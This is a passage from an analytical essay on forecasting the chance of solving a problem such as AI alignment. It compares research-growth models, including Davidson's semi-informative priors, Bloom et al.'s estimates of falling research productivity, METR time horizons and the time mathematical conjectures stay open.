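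1 − exp(−m^(−k)).

For an idea twice as good as the frontier, m is 2, and the chance is 12% if k is 3 and 58% if k is 0.2. These figures assume the old frontier is at its typical level. If we allow for good or bad luck in the earlier draws, the chances become about 11% and 47%.

In this model, output rises in proportion to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/k, so 1/k is the slope b that growth studies try to measure. The rough value of b = 5 for chips corresponds to k = 0.2. A field with k = 3 improves by only 26% when its cumulative effort doubles. Someone who accepts the model can therefore estimate k from growth records and use it to calculate a chance of success. This is an advance on the log-uniform model, which does not use growth records.

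The remaining unknown is m, the quality a solution needs, expressed as a multiple of the frontier. When k is 3, doubling effort gives a 53% chance of producing an idea 1.1 times as good as the frontier and a 0.8% chance of producing one 5 times as good. In this model, m represents the distance to the threshold, which growth records don't contain.

The tail of the distribution must also stay Pareto beyond the best idea found so far, where there is no data. If the best possible idea is only 1.5 times as good as the current best, an idea twice as good will never arrive, even if past ideas fit a Pareto distribution well.

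In Kortum's model, if m and k are known, every draw has the same chance of success, so the hazard rate per unit of effort is constant and the success curve isn't logarithmic. In the log-uniform and Pareto models, the hazard rate falls over most of the range as effort accumulates, because each failure suggests that the problem is harder than we thought. Reaching a threshold m times the frontier in Kortum's model takes around m^k times the effort so far. If we don't know m and give every doubling of m^k the same probability, averaging over the constant hazard rates for different values of m gives a roughly logarithmic success curve again. The logarithm comes from our ignorance of m, as it did in the single-problem model.

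### Small steps and large steps

Growth can also come from improvements that arrive at random times and each raise output by the same proportion. Economists call this a quality ladder. Measured in logarithms, its average growth rate is the average number of steps a year multiplied by the size of each step. A field that grows 10% a year could therefore be taking ten 1% steps a year, or one step a decade that multiplies output by about 2.7.

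If solving the problem means taking the next step, the chance of success within five years is nearly 100% with small steps and 39% with large ones. If the solution instead requires a given level of output, large steps can give the better chance. For example, a 2.7-fold rise in output takes one large step or a hundred small ones, and a field that averages ten small steps a year has almost no chance of taking a hundred in five years.

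| | Ten 1% steps a year | One 100% step a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth | 10% a year | 10% a year |
| Typical yearly deviation from the average | 3% | 32% |
| Chance of at least one step in 5 years | nearly 100% | 39% |
| Chance of a 2.7-fold rise in 5 years | nearly 0% | 39% |
| Chance of a 2.7-fold rise in 10 years | 51% | 63% |
| Chance of a 2.7-fold rise in 15 years | nearly 100% | 78% |

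Two fields can have the same average growth rate but differ in volatility, with one advancing in small steps and the other in large ones. Small steps make the solution's arrival date predictable, while large steps leave a sizeable chance of either early success or a long wait. Someone who worries that advanced AI may arrive within five years would much prefer the field with large steps, while someone with fifteen years to spare would prefer the one with small steps.

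Volatility can be measured, and the solar cost records that Farmer and Lafond collected show how to use it to estimate the chance of a step. Costs fell about 10% a year, with typical shocks of about 15%. If steps caused all of those shocks, each step would have cut costs by about 22% and steps would have come every two and a quarter years, which gives an 89% chance of a step within five years. Other factors, such as the price of materials, also disturb costs, so the true steps were probably smaller and more frequent.

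This works for a single product, but most growth studies measure a whole industry or economy, where the steps average out. If 100 products each take one 100% step a decade, at independent times, their average grows 10% a year with a typical deviation of 3 percentage points. A single product that takes ten 1% steps a year has the same growth and the same deviation. Finding the size of the steps therefore requires separate records for single lines of research, and a young field such as AI safety has few of these.

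### Counting increases in research as trials

A different approach treats research as a series of attempts. Davidson (2021) used it in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. The same mathematics applies to any goal that researchers haven't yet reached, including a solution to a safety problem.

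Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events of unknown probability. After N failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(N + 2) chance of success. The field of AI began in 1956, so at the start of 2020 Davidson counted 64 failed years. The rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson thought this was far too high. Under Laplace's rule, researchers in 1956 would also have had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. It falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

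He therefore let the user choose the probability of success on the first trial, and how strongly failures should lower it. In the simplest version, a first-trial probability of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures. The chance of at least one success in the next j trials is then

j / (N − 1 + n + j).

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 failures and 16 years to come, this gives 4.2%. Another setting, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly the probability falls as failures accumulate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives an example in which a first-trial probability of 1/100 falls after 100 failures to 1/200 with one virtual success, or to 1/110 with ten.

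Calendar years take no account of how much work people do, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years so far. Under this definition, a field that grows quickly gets more trials a year. He derived it from a standard growth equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. Davidson needed φ to be below 1, and he supported this with the finding that growth stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers rose. If we divide both sides by A^φ and add up over time, we get

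A = constant × R^(1/(1−φ))

where R is the total researcher-years. A 1% rise in R therefore always raises A by the same percentage. Davidson then added the assumption that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that each 1% rise in R has the same chance too.

Davidson's model is the most explicit link between growth economics and the chance of reaching a goal. The growth data support the claim that φ is below 1, but its exact value doesn't affect the result because Davidson sets the chance of success per 1% rise in R directly. A 1% rise in research would raise technology by about 2% if φ were 0.5 and by 1% if φ were 0, but the user would enter the same first-trial probability in both cases. Davidson also used the growth of the American research workforce, about 4.3% a year, as a benchmark for how quickly a normal field expands. AI publications had been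 growing faster, at about 11% a year, which raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

Data on technology can't support the added assumption, because they record A and not the arrival of AGI. Davidson named a simple alternative, in which equal absolute increases in A have the same chance of success, so each further 1% of progress is more likely to succeed than the last. He rejected it because he didn't think impressive breakthroughs become more frequent with each 1% rise in technology, and because it would restrict his beliefs about the difficulty of AGI to too narrow a range. Both are reasonable judgements about AI in particular. Someone who thinks alignment will get easier once researchers have powerful AI systems to study might prefer the alternative.

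The result depends mostly on the first-trial probability. If cumulative effort on a safety problem grows 25% a year for ten years, it rises by 1% about 224 times, and each rise counts as one trial. If nobody has worked on the problem before, the chance of solving it is 43% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, 18% with 1/1,000 and 7% with 1/3,000. Past failure matters much less when the first-trial probability is low. If effort has already grown twentyfold without success, which is about 300 failed trials, the 43% falls to 27%, but the 7% falls only to 6%.

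Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from the histories of other ambitious technologies and similar comparisons. He described these arguments as fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 for a calendar year of work on AGI. Combining several definitions of a trial and giving some weight to AGI being impossible, he estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Plausible inputs gave results from 1% to 18%. He left out all evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI, so the estimate was only a starting point for a forecast.

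Davidson's method is closely related to Fallenstein and Mennen's Pareto model. After enough failures, his distribution turns into a Pareto distribution whose α equals the number of virtual successes. His method can't express a log-uniform distribution because it has no endpoint by which success is nearly certain. Davidson disliked using the Pareto distribution from the start of a field, because one year of failure would then imply the same chance of success in the next year as thirty years of failure imply for the next thirty. Setting a low first-trial probability avoids this problem.

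### Are the trials independent?

Research attempts build on each other. The first attempts at an invention usually have no chance, because the materials or theory don't exist yet, and later ones succeed because of what people learned in between. No number of attempts in ancient Greece would have produced an electric light bulb. A model of repeated trials better fits the last stage of the light bulb's invention, when Thomas Edison's laboratory was testing one filament material after another.

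Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, calls the assumption of a constant chance of success "somewhat dubious". A commenter on the LessWrong version went further, calling the approach useless and denying that there is any clear-cut first trial, let alone one whose probability bears on all later trials.

Davidson accepted that the assumption is unrealistic and suggested ways to address it. One is to start counting later, once success has become possible, although the real chance would rise gradually instead of jumping up from zero. Another is to model several steps that researchers must complete in order. With ten steps, and the same total chance over the first 100 years, the yearly chance is lower than in the simple model for about the first 50 years. After that it is higher, but by no more than a factor of about two, because a forecaster who knows only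 that the work is unfinished can't rule out that a single step remains.

His third reply was that we can drop the trials and treat the result as a statement of belief about how much total effort is necessary. He argued that other reasonable distributions with the same inputs would change his forecast by less than a factor of two, though he didn't regard the argument as watertight. This reply seems mathematically right to me, but it gives up part of the link between growth and probability. The growth equation explained why each 1% of effort should have an equal chance of success. Without the trials, the forecast rests on the first-trial probability and a preference for a certain shape of curve, much as Cotton-Barratt's does.

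The factor of two also depends on not knowing how many steps remain. Davidson calculated the chance of success by 2036 when the number is known, using Laplace's rule with a 1956 start. The chance is 20% if one requirement remains. If several independent requirements remain, and researchers have worked on all of them since 1956, it is 4% for two, 0.8% for three and 0.03% for five.

This matters for alignment, where people disagree about whether one central difficulty remains or several. If each requirement has a 20% chance of being met, needing three independent ones makes success 25 times less likely than needing one. Davidson warned that full independence is an aggressive assumption, because quick success on some parts of a problem should make us more hopeful about the others. If the three requirements are partly related, the chance of meeting all of them is between 0.8% and 20%.

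## Growth studies of mature fields

Models based on a field's growth record use one number from it, how much output rises when research effort rises. Economists have estimated this number for computer chips, crops, companies and the American economy. The estimates vary so much that a forecast can change from two years to fifty depending on which field a safety problem is assumed to resemble.

### What Bloom and colleagues measured

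The best-known study, by Bloom and colleagues, rearranges the definition of research productivity into one equation:

growth rate of output = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Many growth models treat research productivity as constant. If it were, a research staff of fixed size could raise output by the same percentage every year forever, and doubling the staff would double the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption against records of output and research effort.

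*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* calculates the effective number of researchers in most fields by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. M. Clancy gives an example in an OECD essay, *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*. An industry that spends $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, has 1,000 effective researchers. If it spends $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000, it still has 1,000, even if half the money goes on equipment in both years. By this method, a safety team that spent half its budget on computing power would count as about twice its real size.

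Chip density grew about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose eighteenfold, so research productivity fell 6.8% a year, halving every ten years. Research productivity for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat fell about 5% a year.

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured research output by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. In the 2017 working paper, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. The rise in effort accounts for most of that fall, since TFP growth slowed by less than a factor of two. At this rate, the economy must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

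"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical progress in years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy has risen roughly linearly. It measures research effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006.

Estimates of research productivity depend heavily on whether research effort is measured in publications or clinical trials. Between 1975 and 2006, cancer publications rose 3.5-fold and clinical trials 14-fold. Using the same figures for lives saved, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 when measured per publication and 4.8 when measured per trial. Anyone who estimates cumulative effort on alignment must likewise choose among papers, people and money, with far fewer records to check the estimate against.

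The productivity of cancer research, measured as lives saved per publication, also rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas new ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later.

### How fast returns diminish

A falling research productivity doesn't show that a field is hard to advance. It fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips improved far more for each percentage increase in effort. To separate the two, the working paper lets research productivity depend on how far the field has already come:

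growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of output, S is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant. If β is 0, research productivity never changes. If β is 1, doubling the level of output halves the growth that a given number of researchers can produce. The estimate of β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which output grows. For chips that is about 7 divided by 35, or 0.2. For the economy it is about 5 divided by 1.5, or more than 3.

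This is the Jones equation that Davidson used, with β equal to 1 − φ. If output is measured in logarithms, the slope b is therefore 1/β once the early work is a small part of the total. The last column below gives b calculated this way from estimates in the working paper.

| Output measure | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Output multiplies by, when cumulative effort doubles |
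|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 32 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 1.88 |
| Cotton yields, version 1 | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 1.23 |
| Corn yields, version 2 | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 1.17 |
| Corn yields, version 1 | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 1.10 |

The two versions of the corn calculation give quite different values of β, although both cover the same forty years. For cotton, the second version gives a negative β because research productivity rose 1.3% a year.

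Suppose that success requires a tenfold improvement in some measure, and that cumulative effort grows 35% a year. If the problem responds to effort as chip density has, effort must grow by about 58%, which takes a year and a half. If it responds as the whole economy has, effort must grow about 2,500-fold, which takes 26 years. With the higher corn figure, it takes 55 years. A forecaster with a twenty-year deadline would therefore predict success or failure depending on the field chosen for comparison, even though this example fixes the size of the improvement needed.

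The estimates also assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas in a year. If researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, the same cumulative effort produces fewer ideas when more people do it in less time. Suppose 200 people produce only 1.5 times as many ideas a year as 100 people do. Then 100 people working for ten years produce a third more ideas than 200 people working for five. Growth records from fields that expanded gradually give little idea of how large this loss would be in a rush to meet a deadline.

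### Counting discoveries

Rescher inferred logarithmic returns from counts of first-rate discoveries. According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher's proposed explanation was that the limits of scientific instruments hold discovery back. Cotton-Barratt thought this explanation applied only to fairly restricted domains.

Judging which discoveries are first-rate takes hindsight. Clancy describes a related count by Cauwels and Sornette, who used two reference works to list exceptional physicists and life scientists since 1750. These scientists' share of the population rose until about 1950 and has fallen since. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because recent work has had less time to win recognition and large teams now do much of the research. Cauwels and Sornette tried to correct statistically for the delay in recognition.

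Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grows logarithmically with the total number of contributors in mature fields, and as the square root of the total in young ones. The difference is hard to see early on. Suppose a field has grown from 400 contributors to 1,600, and its first-rate contributors from 20 to 40. Both curves fit these figures. At 6,400 contributors, the square-root curve gives 80 first-rate contributors and the logarithmic curve gives 60. At 25,600, they give 160 and 80, so applying the mature pattern to a young field of that size would underestimate its first-rate contributors by half. The early rise in the productivity of cancer research is consistent with this difference between young and mature fields, though neither result shows when a young field changes to the mature pattern.

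New drug approvals are closer to the quantity a safety model needs, because each approval is a yes-or-no decision by a regulator. US approvals rose roughly linearly while resources grew exponentially, which fits logarithmic returns. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity for new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) fell 3.5% a year from 1970 to 2015, to about a fifth of its starting level. Cotton-Barratt cautioned that running out of easy discoveries may not fully explain the drug record.

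To estimate the chance of finding a drug for a particular disease, one would also need to know how many diseases researchers worked on without success and how much they spent on each.

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to count knowledge on a much larger scale in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, using 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million patents. Their index treats each citation as one paper inheriting ideas from another, and measures how much the resulting structure reduces uncertainty about the network. Publications grew exponentially while the index grew almost linearly, both in science as a whole and in individual disciplines.

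This result may be due in large part to how the index is defined. Kang and colleagues define it as the difference between two entropies, which are measures of uncertainty. The entropy of a network of N papers can't exceed the logarithm of N, so neither can the index. If the number of papers grows exponentially, this limit grows only linearly. The index therefore couldn't have sustained exponential growth, so finding that it grew linearly is weak evidence about knowledge. Kang and colleagues also say that their index isn't yet widely accepted and that it ignores what the papers mean.

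Their finding about turning points is more useful for a forecaster. In many disciplines the index rises linearly, then continues linearly at a different slope, and these turning points are more common when a field has just produced a highly disruptive paper. The number of publications shows no distinctive change around them. If that is right, the return on effort can change abruptly even when the amount of effort does not, and a slope measured before a breakthrough would be wrong afterwards.

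### Percentages or absolute amounts

The sharpest criticism of the growth data is about the unit of output. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage. On that definition, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers.

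Guzey and colleagues also object that the case studies measure progress in different units, such as percentages for chips and years of life for medicine. They argue that the results therefore can't be combined into a claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere.

Bloom and colleagues accept part of this. In the working paper, they call the percentage unit "clearly just a convenient definition" and suggest that a more accurate title might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They chose percentages because, in standard growth models, steady percentage growth in incomes requires steady percentage improvements in technology.

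The choice of unit matters less outside the chip industry. Guzey and colleagues observe that crop yields and TFP have risen linearly. If so, the yearly gains stayed about the same size while research effort rose, so the gain per researcher fell in absolute terms too. For chips, whether the gain per researcher fell depends on the unit, because the yearly gain in transistors grew enormously.

Even for corn, one of the world's most closely studied crops, 28 years of yield data would fit either linear or logarithmic returns to research. According to Clancy, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from about 100. Some economists conclude that ideas were no harder to find, because the same effort kept producing the same absolute gain. Under logarithmic returns, constant effort should produce shrinking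 gains. But if all the research before 1980 was worth 30 years of work at the 1980 rate, a logarithmic curve with the same start and end points would never be more than 3.5 bushels above the straight line, and a bad summer can change the harvest by more than that.

### Something other than ideas

Output may also grow slowly for reasons unrelated to research. Guzey and colleagues note that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, average crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. They conclude that TFP is a very poor measure of innovation because recessions and many other things affect it.

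This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to borrow the economy's β of 3.4, but it gives much less support to the idea that research productivity is constant. If growth had kept pace with the 23-fold rise in research effort, an economy that began at 1.5% a year would now be growing at about 35% a year, and measurement error is unlikely to hide growth that fast.

Estimates of research effort are also uncertain. Bloom and colleagues' headline estimate of an eighteenfold rise counts all the research spending of the main chip companies, and a narrower count of the companies' semiconductor work reduces the rise to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues add guesses about the spread of semiconductors to other products, the loss of talented engineers to software and the growing bureaucracy of old companies. Together these would erase the rise, though they call it implausible that the true number of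 researchers stayed constant. The science blog Nintil notes that Intel strongly affects some of the chip estimates and raises the possibility that some companies got worse at research.

The cause affects how one should use the slope. If each improvement is inherently harder than the last, a new organisation with good managers would meet the same difficulty. If the cause is ageing companies, it might do much better than the record suggests. Clancy lists other institutional explanations, including companies' retreat from basic science and the growing pressure on scientists to collect citations.

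The most detailed recent challenge is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which separates how well research produces ideas from how well ideas produce growth. It links American patents to census records of all employer businesses from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose across these companies but fell among the publicly traded ones that many earlier studies relied on, so part of the apparent decline comes from which companies were sampled. When Fort and colleagues counted only citations from other companies or only breakthrough patents, the ratio rose in both groups.

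Fort and colleagues also estimated how a company's patents respond when it changes its research spending. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.8% more. The link between growth in a company's patents and growth in its sales per worker did not weaken over time. The growth in sales per worker not explained by patents did decline, which may reflect regulation, market structure or weaker benefits from other companies' ideas.

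They acknowledge that patents cover only some of the ideas people have. Unpatented ideas may matter more for growth, and may be getting scarcer. The estimates also aren't causal, since a company may spend more on research because it already expects to have something to patent. The study is still a strong reason to doubt that the falling ratio of growth to researchers measures only the difficulty of research. It also includes a warning that a modeller can always match the record by choosing a different β for each industry and period, so a good fit in one field is weak evidence that the value will hold in the next.

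Guzey and colleagues also argue that technology advances mainly when new inventions replace old ones, as cars replaced horses, so studies of one technology at a time would miss this kind of progress. Bloom and colleagues can reply that productivity also falls in the medical records, which cover successive kinds of treatment from chemotherapy to newer methods. The objection still has some force for a single problem, because the solution may come from a different approach whose progress the chosen output measure didn't track.

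### AI software

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that AI software efficiency has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. In the growth equation, this means a β below 1, as with chips. The paper uses Epoch AI's finding that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. The price of running models of equal quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, and Forethought settles on a halving time of about 6 months for software alone. Improvement in other algorithms varies much more, and close to half of the families in one survey showed essentially no improvement on large problems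 over several decades. All of these figures describe the resources needed to reach a given level of performance, so they don't measure progress in making systems safe. They may matter more for the deadline, because Forethought argues that such returns could let AI systems that do AI research speed up their own development.

### What the records leave out

Growth studies give a modeller a range for the slope b, the fourth of the seven assumptions. They also help with the fifth, the path of effort, by showing how much research had to expand to keep progress steady in the past. They mostly give reasons for caution about the first assumption, that the output measure tracks what success requires, because economists disagree about the right measure even for corn.

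The records contain nothing about the other four, which concern the threshold, partial credit, the deadline and the chance that a problem has no solution. A drug that fails its last trial adds to research spending but doesn't appear in the list of approvals, whether it nearly worked or never could have. Kang and colleagues also studied how long mathematicians took to prove 61 conjectures, but the sample includes only proved conjectures, so it can't show how often a conjecture stays open.

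The choice of fields adds the same bias as Farmer and Lafond's selection of improving technologies. Economists study chip density and crop yields because both have long records of improvement. Bloom and colleagues mention aeroplane speed as a case where returns may diminish much faster, but don't estimate a β for it.

The company data show how failures can disappear from a sample. Bloom and colleagues dropped every decade in which a company's sales or other output measure shrank, reasonably arguing that innovation doesn't cause shrinking. As a check, they put these cases back, which raised the three-decade sample from 469 companies to 986. This hardly affected their conclusion, since research productivity still fell almost eightfold, compared with ninefold before. But in that check they entered any growth below 1% a year as 1%, so they counted a company whose sales had collapsed as one that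 was growing slowly.

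## Historical records of single goals and unsolved problems

Growth studies leave out goals that nobody has reached, but a list of goals can include them. The list's usefulness to a forecaster depends on the goals. Some goals, such as beating the world chess champion, lie at a known point on a scale that people already measure, so the trend on that scale gives a rough date. An unproved conjecture or an uncured disease has no such scale, so a forecaster has to look at how often people have solved similar problems and how long that took.

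### Chess ratings

Chess federations rank players with the Elo system, which converts results into ratings. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point, should be

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A program rated 200 points below the world champion should score 24% against the champion, and a program with the same rating as the champion should score 50%. The rating therefore measures the playing strength the goal requires, and the champion's rating is the threshold.

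Suppose the best program is rated 2,400, the champion stays at 2,800, and programs gain an average of 50 points a year, with typical yearly shocks of 50 points. The chance that the best program is at least level with the champion is 21% after six years, 50% after eight and 74% after ten. If the champion is 50 points stronger than their rating, the expected date is only a year later.

In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No program had a rating yet, so they had no trend to extend, and it took about forty years. By the 1990s programs had been playing rated games for more than two decades. IBM's Deep Blue lost a six-game match to the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. IBM had improved the machine in between, but luck may also have helped, since a short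 match between near equals can go either way. A rating trend can therefore predict roughly when programs will catch up with the human champion, but not which match they will win.

### Time horizons and the automated coder

A similar scale now exists for AI systems that write software. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 80% horizon, which requires an 80% success rate, is shorter than its 50% horizon.

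The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses these measurements to predict the arrival of an "automated coder". It defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Unlike the chess champion, this milestone has no measured position on the scale, so each forecaster has to judge how long a horizon it requires.

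In the April 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he requires from three years to one because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The group added newer models and switched to a newer version of METR's data. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Cutting the requirement by a factor of three removes 1.6 doublings, which would take six to seven months at 4 to 4.5 months per doubling. That is roughly a third of the whole change. No measurement of time horizons could have justified this part of the revision, because it concerns where the threshold lies, not how fast models approach it.

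Fast growth makes disagreements about the threshold less important. If two forecasters' estimates of the required horizon differ by a factor of ten, they are 3.3 doublings apart, which is 13 to 15 months at current rates. In the solar example, closing a threefold gap in price took 11 years. A forecaster in a slow field needs to know the threshold much more accurately to get the date right.

The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, use the same horizon data but still disagree by about two years. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, about as much as Kokotajlo's did. Lifland now estimates a doubling time of 4.5 months, which differs from Kokotajlo's estimate by half a month. Going from a two-hour horizon to a working year takes ten doublings, so this difference adds up to only five months. Most of the gap must therefore come from their other assumptions.

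A straight extrapolation like this one is only a rough guide to their method. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original model used time horizons to set how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need. The summer update shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

The milestone will also be harder to recognise than a chess result. Nobody will see a company choose between its engineers and its AI systems, so forecasters could disagree about whether the date has passed. The AI Futures Project admits flaws in the horizon trend but considers it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

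### One disease

Researchers usually can't measure how far they are from curing a particular disease. Alois Alzheimer described the disease named after him in 1906, and doctors still can't cure it. That record is equally consistent with a cure that needs 10% more work and one that needs a hundred times more.

Whether researchers have succeeded also depends on how success is defined. In 2023 American regulators fully approved lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that slowed patients' decline by about a quarter over 18 months in its main trial. This counts as a success if the goal was a drug that slows the disease, but not if the goal was a cure or a drug that stops the decline.

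Other diseases offer comparisons, but there is no obvious rule for choosing among them. Virologists identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989, and by 2014 doctors had drugs that cured more than nine in ten patients. Virologists identified HIV in 1983, and by 1996 doctors had combinations of drugs that could control it, but there is still no cure for most patients. Researchers knew the cause of both diseases early on but still argue about the cause of Alzheimer's. A forecaster who picks hepatitis C as the comparison will be much more hopeful about a cure for Alzheimer's than one who picks HIV.

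A frequency of success would be more useful than a comparison. Suppose someone listed the 40 worst diseases that had no effective treatment in 1980 and found that 14 had one by 2020. The list would suggest a 35% chance over forty years for a disease of that kind, and data on spending for each disease would show how the chance varied with effort. Totals of new drug approvals can't provide this frequency because they omit the 26 diseases that still had no effective treatment. Mathematicians have come closer to making such a list, because a conjecture has an exact statement and the date it was proposed is usually known.

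### How long conjectures stay open

In a 2010 New Scientist article, Arbesman and Courtland used how long 18 mathematical problems had taken to solve to forecast when somebody would settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They gave it roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. Readers objected that the sample contained only solved problems.

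Averaging only the solved problems can seriously underestimate how long problems take to solve. Suppose mathematicians posed 100 conjectures in 1960, and each open conjecture had a 1% chance of being proved every year. The average wait would be 100 years. By 2010 mathematicians would have proved about 39 of them, after an average of 23 years, so averaging only those would underestimate the wait by a factor of more than four. Kang and colleagues found no significant change in the waiting times of conjectures proved since 1960, but for the same reason, this doesn't show whether conjectures in general had become harder.

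Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, included open problems as well as resolved ones. They looked up when each of the about 160 conjectures on Wikipedia's list was stated and, if applicable, resolved. They couldn't date 16 of them, which left 144. By January 2012, 60 of these had been proved or disproved and 84 were open.

For a solved conjecture, Hisano and Sornette used the time from statement to solution, and for an open one, its age in 2012. If the process doesn't change over time and the chance of a solution is the same every year, the two sets of numbers should follow the same curve. They removed every time shorter than 20 years because the list seemed to be missing many conjectures with intermediate waits. The remaining times in the two sets followed the same curve, apart from a few of the longest waits.

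But the process does change. The number of new conjectures grew about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years, which is close to the growth of the world's population. A list made in 2012 would therefore contain few old conjectures even if mathematicians had never solved any. Both curves lay close to the line that this growth alone would produce. Hisano and Sornette warn of this effect when they write that growth in the number of mathematicians "essentially hides the true distribution".

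Hisano and Sornette then simulated lists of conjectures whose numbers grew 2% a year, drawing the waiting times from four families of distributions. In the family with a constant chance of success, a rate of 0.01 a year fitted best, which means an average wait of 100 years. The other three families fitted about as well. Hisano and Sornette chose the constant rate because it was the simplest, and concluded only that they couldn't reject it.

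Distributions that fit the data equally well can give different forecasts, especially for old problems. One of them is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. For a conjecture open for 100 years, the chance of a solution in the next 50 years is 39% with the constant rate and 32% with the fitted lognormal. For one open for 300 years, the chance is still 39% with the constant rate but only about 20% with the lognormal.

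Hisano and Sornette used the constant rate to revise the forecast for P versus NP to 41% by 2024. That is the chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when Stephen Cook formulated the problem. But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution. With a constant rate, those years don't affect the future, so the chance for the remaining 12 years was 11%. Hisano and Sornette also mention allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians, but if the rate rose 2% a year from 2012, the chance would be only 13%. The problem was still open at the end of 2024, which is compatible with all of these forecasts.

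AI Impacts, a research group, made its own list of mathematical conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated it in 2020. The group used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that counts the years survived by patients who are still alive at the end of a study. Here it counts the years that unresolved conjectures have stayed open. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the data fit an exponential curve closely, with half of conjectures resolved within 117 years.

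This corresponds to a rate of about 0.006 a year, compared with 0.01 in the earlier study. The chance of solving a given conjecture within ten years is 6% at the lower rate and 10% at the higher one. The rates differ by a factor of 1.7 even though both lists came from Wikipedia, so that factor is a reasonable minimum for the uncertainty.

Bergal lists several biases that could push the estimate either way. People may remember old conjectures more easily if they were solved, which would make the time to a solution look shorter than it is. Especially hard conjectures may also be more famous, and this would make it look longer. She suggests that the data may help set a starting estimate for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones.

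### Years or effort

A yearly rate is hard to apply to a field whose size is changing quickly. Nobody recorded how much work mathematicians did on each conjecture, and different assumptions about that work lead to the same waiting times.

Suppose first that cumulative effort on a conjecture grows 2% a year, as the number of mathematicians does, and that difficulty follows the Pareto model, in which every doubling of effort has the same chance of success. The chance of a solution each year is then α × 2%. With α = 0.5, the chance is 1% a year, the same as Hisano and Sornette's rate.

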